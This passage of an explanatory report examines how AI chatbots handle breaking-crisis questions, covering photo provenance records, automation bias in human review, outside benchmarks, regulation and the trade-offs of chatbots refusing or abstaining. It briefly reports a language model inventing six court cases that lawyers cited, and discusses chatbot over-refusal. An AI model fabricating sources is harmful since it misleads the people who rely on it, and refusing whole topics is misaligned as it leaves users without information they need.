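The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, argues that "no advice is better than bad advice" when people ask about public services. That is sensible if the user can call the office in the morning. But someone in Velm who asks whether the road out of town is safe has to decide tonight, and waiting has its own risks. A good refusal would therefore still include which roads reporters or officials have mentioned, when they did so, and whom to call.

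### Signed records for photographs

C2PA is a technical standard for recording where an image came from and how people have changed it. It takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The system works roughly like this:

1. The camera calculates a hash of the picture, like those that investigators use to protect evidence.
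2. It stores the hash with details such as the time and the camera model, then signs the record with a secret digital key.
3. Editing software that supports the standard adds a signed entry for each set of changes.
4. A viewer's software checks the signatures and confirms that the picture still matches the latest hash.

Such records could have prevented both errors about the Velm bakery. The resident's photograph would have carried a record from the evening of 4 May, and the photograph of the other fire one from 2023. Unlike a watermark from an image generator, a C2PA record can help show that a picture is authentic as well as expose a fake.

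Most authentic pictures still arrive without an embedded record of their origin. Many phones don't create the record, screenshots don't preserve it, and social platforms often remove it during upload. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms, and only one told users that the video wasn't real.

A missing record is very weak evidence that a war photograph is fake. Suppose that 2% of authentic war photographs reach a verifier with a record and that no fakes do. Then 98% of authentic photographs and all fakes arrive without one. By Bayes' rule, if a photograph had a 50% chance of being authentic before the check, finding no record lowers that chance only to 49.5%.

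A missing record would be stronger evidence against a picture if the standard became common. If 90% of authentic pictures carried a record, a missing one would cut the chance that a picture is authentic from 50% to 9%. Most people would benefit, but it would be much harder to believe a witness who had an old phone, or who removed the record because it might help soldiers identify the photographer. The standard may give the least protection to people documenting the worst abuses.

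A valid record can also mislead. In September 2025, Nikon withdrew the certificates for its signing service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign an image it had not taken. Someone can also photograph a fake picture on a screen and get a genuine signature. Even a perfect record of the ruined bakery would not show who fired the shell.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

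Human review, in which a person checks the model's answer before anyone acts on it, fails when the reviewer trusts the answer too much. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that even skilled professionals rely on plausible but wrong output, especially when they lack the time to examine it. One of their examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had invented.

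Some evidence that more time helps people catch AI errors comes from outside news. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2022), people predicted students' performance with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted its wrong predictions about half the time when they had 10 seconds, and still did so about a third of the time when they had 25 seconds.

Expertise is not a complete defence either. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), radiologists rated breast scans after seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Reading scans differs from checking war reports, and direct evidence about verifiers working to a deadline is scarce. But radiologists can examine the whole scan, while an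 officer checking a report may have only a model's summary of a ship's manifest.

Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* says people follow bad automated advice because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. Having reviewers write down their own view before they see the model's answer could help with the second problem. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that techniques of this kind reduced overreliance on AI. People disliked the designs that worked best, so an organisation in a hurry may be tempted to switch them off.

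Review also tends to catch only one kind of error. A check just before somebody acts, as with the Chinese ship, can stop a false report but cannot recover a true one that the model ranked near the bottom. Spending three minutes on each of the 4,000 messages from Velm would take 200 hours, so an aid agency could review every report that would send out a team, plus a sample of the low-ranked messages that mention deaths or injuries.

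A reviewer may have no more information about a new event than the model had, in which case rereading the answer adds nothing. Review helps when the reviewer, for example, opens the original message, phones a clinic or asks for a manifest.

### Testing the products from outside

One good answer doesn't show that a chatbot is reliable. In the report on its trial, Full Fact wrote that no independent, public-interest body systematically evaluated whether chatbots' information was accurate, timely and consistent. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes Full Fact's response, a public test of leading models that outsiders can audit.

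Full Fact has now published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first in a series of reports on its benchmark. *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, from the trade site Disrupts, describes a ten-week audit of five models that found persistent failures on time-sensitive civic facts. A test that runs for weeks can catch answers that change from day to day, which a one-time test would miss.

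Companies could train their models on a benchmark's published questions. Artificial Analysis limits this risk by keeping most of its questions private. When it compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions in October 2026, the averages differed by only 0.2 points, so training on the published questions does not seem to have distorted the results. A benchmark on current news is safer still if it uses new questions each week.

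Testers' limited access to the consumer apps is a bigger problem. Full Fact used developer channels in its trial because it could not tell which versions people had in the companies' apps, and this led to an argument over its methods. Companies could settle that argument by letting independent testers put large numbers of questions to the apps and by disclosing which model produced each answer.

Benchmarks mainly give companies a reason to fix failures and give users a rough idea of which products to distrust. Even a good one can't help someone who asks about an explosion tonight, because the results arrive later, and the company may have replaced the model by then. To serve these purposes for breaking news, the tests need to include true reports as well as false ones.

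### What companies promise and what the law requires

OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search the web based on what the user asks, and Perplexity advertises real-time content from the web, but neither claim is a policy for a crisis. CJR objects that telling users to remember a chatbot's limits makes them responsible for a decision they can't see. Google turns off AI Overviews for some breaking stories, which is closer to a policy. Other companies could publish similar rules on which questions always trigger a search, what the chatbot does when it finds only one source, and how they correct an answer that many people have already received.

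The EU's Digital Services Act contains the most specific power for emergencies. It lets the European Commission require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how they contribute to a serious threat to public security or health, and to act on it. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. But the Commission first needs a recommendation from a board of national regulators, so the power is of little use in the first hours of an emergency. The EU also adopted the Act shortly before ChatGPT's launch, and it does not mention chatbots. Grok is easier to bring under the Act than a chatbot with its own app, because it is part of a platform that the Act already covers.

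The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated images in a way that software can read. This rule helps identify some fakes but does not require chatbots to get the news right.

Britain's Online Safety Act deals mainly with illegal content and harm to children. It also makes it an offence to send a message knowing it is false and intending it to cause harm, but this does not cover a chatbot's mistake. The MPs who investigated the Southport riots heard that the Act would have made little difference to the misleading posts even if it had been fully in force. Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, told an event reported by Computer Weekly that British regulation relies more on principles than on detailed rules because the government favours innovation.

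In the United States, a law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It is less clear whether the law also covers text that a company's own chatbot writes. A person falsely named as a killer by a chatbot could try to sue for defamation, but someone who stayed in a town because a chatbot wrongly dismissed a warning would have a much harder case to make.

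### Would strict safeguards push people towards worse sources?

People who get no answer from a chatbot will look elsewhere, possibly somewhere worse. Search engines did worse than chatbots in NPR's propaganda test. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that about one in eight voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 British election, and found little evidence that chatbots left people less informed. A company that blocked every question about politics or war would therefore remove a source that is often better than the alternatives.

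This is a good argument against refusing whole topics, but a much weaker one against abstaining on particular claims, because a new explosion lacks the years of coverage that election issues have. Whether abstaining helps depends on how often the chatbot would have been wrong on the questions it declines, compared with the sources its users turn to instead. Suppose it declines 100 questions and the users turn to social media posts that are wrong 30 times. Declining would mislead 20 more people if the chatbot would have been wrong 10 times, and 20 fewer if it would have been wrong 50 times.

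Nobody has measured both numbers for the first hours of a crisis, so companies can't yet set the threshold with much confidence. They can reduce the harm from a poorly set threshold by having the chatbot share the evidence even when it withholds a verdict. For the rumoured hospital strike in Velm, it could answer: "I can't confirm this. As of 21:10, every report I found repeats one anonymous post, and the hospital has not commented. Follow local emergency instructions, and don't wait for confirmation if you are in danger."
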